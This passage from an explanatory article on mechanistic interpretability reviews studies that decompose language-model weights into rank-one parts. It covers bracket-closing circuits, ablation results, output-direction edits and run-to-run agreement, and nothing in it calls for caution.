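The surviving parts suggest a sequence of steps. In the second layer, attention moves information about the opening bracket to the position of `v`, using both the recent-token pair and the pair that responds to boundaries. In the third layer, this information helps trigger a more specific query, which matches keys for opening brackets and quotation marks. The layer then copies more information about the bracket's type. Finally, the MLPs in the third and fourth layers raise the score of `>`.

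The researchers tested these steps by removing parts from the original model:

| Removed subcomponents | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| None | 0.547 |
| One in the fourth layer's MLP | 0.158 |
| One in the third layer's MLP | 0.243 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| Second-layer attention outputs at `v` | 0.015 |
| Third-layer attention outputs at `v` | 0.020 |

After the last of these removals, the probability of a closing round bracket rose from 0.079 to 0.279, and of a closing square bracket from 0.015 to 0.075. The model still favoured a closing bracket but had lost much of the information about which kind. These changes together are more convincing than the fall from 0.547 alone, because general damage would probably not have such a specific effect.

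Most of the 158 subcomponents remain unexplained. A circuit of 14 also predicts `>` if the researchers remove everything else, but it fails completely under worst-case removals. They found the same contrast for "The princess lost", which the full model continues with "her" with a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six subcomponents raised the probability to 0.895, but it fell below 0.0005 when a search for the worst case chose which of the others to leave in. Under the same search, a circuit of 150 subcomponents kept the probability at 0.443.

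The six parts therefore raise the score of "her" but do not suppress competing words, which requires many of the other parts. Bushnaq and colleagues believe this problem affects much of the research on circuits, because the usual test removes everything outside the circuit at once. A circuit that passes that test can be sufficient for an answer without fully explaining how the model normally reaches it.

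The links between parts are also approximate. The researchers estimate each link from a gradient, which measures how a small change in one part would affect another on that particular text. The resulting diagram shows where information flows, but it isn't enough to compute the model's output.

### Editing the parts

If a subcomponent really reads one thing and writes another, changing what it writes should change the model's behaviour predictably. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues used six subcomponents they found in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in `:)`, but hardly at all to colons elsewhere. They replaced one subcomponent's output direction U_c with the direction that raises the score of the letter o, and left its input direction V_c unchanged. The edit made the model favour the surprised face, `:o`.

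For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned a small addition to the same matrix to produce the same behaviour. With 947 examples, fine-tuning gave a better balance than the manual edit between raising the probability of o and leaving other predictions unchanged. With 10 examples, it did better than the edit on the tokens around emoticons but worse on text in general. The researchers had used the subcomponent to select these examples, so the fine-tuning also benefited from the decomposition. They describe the emoticon example as cherry-picked, since few behaviours have parts so clearly specific to them.

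*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) provides a more demanding test. It decomposes only the parts of a model that process a chosen set of inputs. The rest of each matrix goes into a single remainder, which can be as complex as necessary. On the chosen inputs, the subcomponents must reproduce the output even when the search removes the remainder. On ordinary text, the remainder stays in place, and a penalty discourages the subcomponents from interfering.

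They applied the method to a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, not counting embeddings, using just two lines of Python code. The model completes "import numpy as" with "np" and "import pandas as" with "pd", the libraries' standard abbreviations. The decomposition found 248 subcomponents, some specific to one line and others shared. Removing the line-specific ones stopped the model from completing either line correctly but barely changed its predictions on other text (KL divergence below 0.01).

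This result required training the decomposition on ordinary text. When Vigouroux and Sharkey trained one on the two lines alone, it reproduced the correct completions, but removing its parts made the model's predictions on other text much worse. Two lines of code use only a few directions in the model's activations, so they do not determine what a part should do in any other direction.

Finally, they swapped the output directions of a part specific to "np" and a part specific to "pd", in both an attention layer and an MLP. The edited model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", including in longer programs. On most other tokens the divergence was below 0.1. They tried only these two swaps, so they did not pick the best result from many attempts. Training had tested removing parts but never exchanging their outputs, so the result is good evidence that each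 part carries a specific association. But the associations are short, memorized phrases, and Vigouroux and Sharkey expect knowledge about the world to be harder to edit.

### Agreement between runs

If the subcomponents were *the* mechanisms of the network, repeating the decomposition from a different random start should find them again. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this with the *mean maximum cosine similarity*, which takes the similarity between each subcomponent in one run and its closest match in another, and averages the results. A value of 1 means that every subcomponent has an exact counterpart.

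| What they compared | Trained | Before training |
|---|---|---|
| Output directions, U | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| Input directions, V | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Whole rank-one subcomponents | 0.28 | 0.01 |

The third value is lower because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their input and output directions. With 0.48 and 0.52, that would be about 0.25. The runs agree much more than expected by chance, but the typical part has no close counterpart in another run. The average of 0.28 might also come from a mixture in which some parts recur almost exactly and others not at all, so it would be useful to know whether the bracket-closing parts in particular reappear in other runs.

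Transcoders trained in the usual way agree better, scoring 0.81 if they imitate one layer and 0.61 if their features affect several layers. When trained on the final output, they score 0.44 and 0.35, about the same as the decomposition or somewhat lower. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from training on the final output, because many different sets of parts can produce the same output.

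Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these figures. They suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. The two-by-two matrix shows how this could happen, because when inputs point in all directions there is no reason to prefer one split. But the low agreement could also mean that training stops at imperfect solutions, and the worst-case tests show that this decomposition is imperfect. In either case, a single run is not enough evidence to call the parts it finds the network's own mechanisms.

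Agreement was stronger in the targeted version. Vigouroux and Sharkey ran it twice on the two lines of Python with the four-layer model, and the input directions in particular were very similar. They also decomposed the model for each line separately. Of the 77 subcomponents found for both lines together, 69 had a strong match in at least one of these runs. Such a narrow task probably allows fewer alternative decompositions, so this does not show that decompositions of a whole model would agree as well.

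### Using activations to choose the parts

The features that a model represents can also help narrow the choice. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) learn features and weight parts together. An encoder converts the model's activations into a long list of features, of which only about 32 are active per token on average. Each feature switches on one rank-one part, and the active parts together have to reproduce the matrix's output.

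This requires matching only the matrix's own output, so the training signal doesn't have to pass through the rest of the model. That let Cao and colleagues work with much larger models, up to Qwen-3-8B (about 8 billion parameters). For their main comparison, though, they decomposed a single matrix in each of three models.

To measure how easy the parts are to interpret, Cao and colleagues gave a language model four texts on which one part was active and one on which a different part was active, and asked it to find the odd one out. For parts of Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with their method and 20% with the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the rate expected from guessing. The parts found by Cao and colleagues' method also overlapped much less in the tokens on which they were active. They report a clear advantage on Qwen-3-8B as well.

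Bushnaq and colleagues warn that their method usually needs extensive tuning for a new model, so a score no better than guessing might partly reflect poor settings. On their own four-layer model, the parts the method found were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features once the researchers ignored very low importance values.

Cao and colleagues also applied their method to GPT-2 small completing sentences about Mary and John. Without telling the method which attention heads matter, they recovered parts that match steps other researchers had identified. For example, one part in an early head detects that a name has been repeated, and its output feeds a later head that helps the model avoid that name. This is a useful check against earlier work, though that work is itself a human interpretation of the circuit.

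The method drops some of the original requirements to reach its scale. Cao and colleagues tested the penalties that make the parts add up to the weights and survive arbitrary removals, but left them out because their effects were mixed or negative. The resulting parts may be easier to understand, but the method does not require them to pass the test meant to rule out a lookup table.

### A rule is not a grammar

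The bracket experiment shows that some parts of the model's weights carry forward the type of an open bracket and use it to predict the matching one. This is one rule of the process behind technical text, but a process that generates nested brackets must also track the order in which they opened. After `( < u`, the angle bracket must close first, while after `< ( u`, the round bracket must. The circuit came from a text with a single open bracket, so it doesn't show whether the model handles this order correctly or fails at some depth, as some of the extracted automata did. Testing the model's outputs on nested examples would be the quickest way to find out, and a decomposition could then show whether the same parts are responsible.

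In principle, researchers could combine many such rules into a larger account. If the parts needed for one input give the right output whichever other parts are present, then the combined parts for two inputs should work for both. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to extend explanations this way from single texts to whole kinds of text. This requires robustness to removal, which their current decomposition only partly achieves.

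Another experiment by Vigouroux and Sharkey comes closest so far to finding all the subcomponents for one language. They targeted CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages, and found 1,638 subcomponents in the four-layer model, using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these subcomponents had a KL divergence from the original of about 0.6 on CSS and at least 2 on every other language they tried. Given English, it tended to predict "the" repeatedly. Some individual subcomponents were specific to CSS, including one that was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

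This shows that the researchers could separate much of what the model uses for CSS from the rest. But the list of 1,638 parts does not yet describe a process because, unlike a set of transition operators, it doesn't identify the states or how tokens change them. To describe the process, researchers would have to work out how the parts combine in the attention layers and at the MLP neurons, where their effects do not simply add up. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results for the MLP neurons.

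Processes like Mess3 also pose a more basic difficulty. Every token changes the belief, so a network may need the weights for the update on every input. Preferring fewer parts per input then doesn't determine how to divide those weights, as with the two-by-two matrix with inputs in all directions. The pair that directs attention to recent tokens is active almost everywhere and resembles the fading attention in the Mess3 network, but no theory predicts how fast attention should fade in a language model. Decomposing a network trained on Mess3 would be a good test, because one could check whether the parts that are always active still reveal the decay rate of 0.55.
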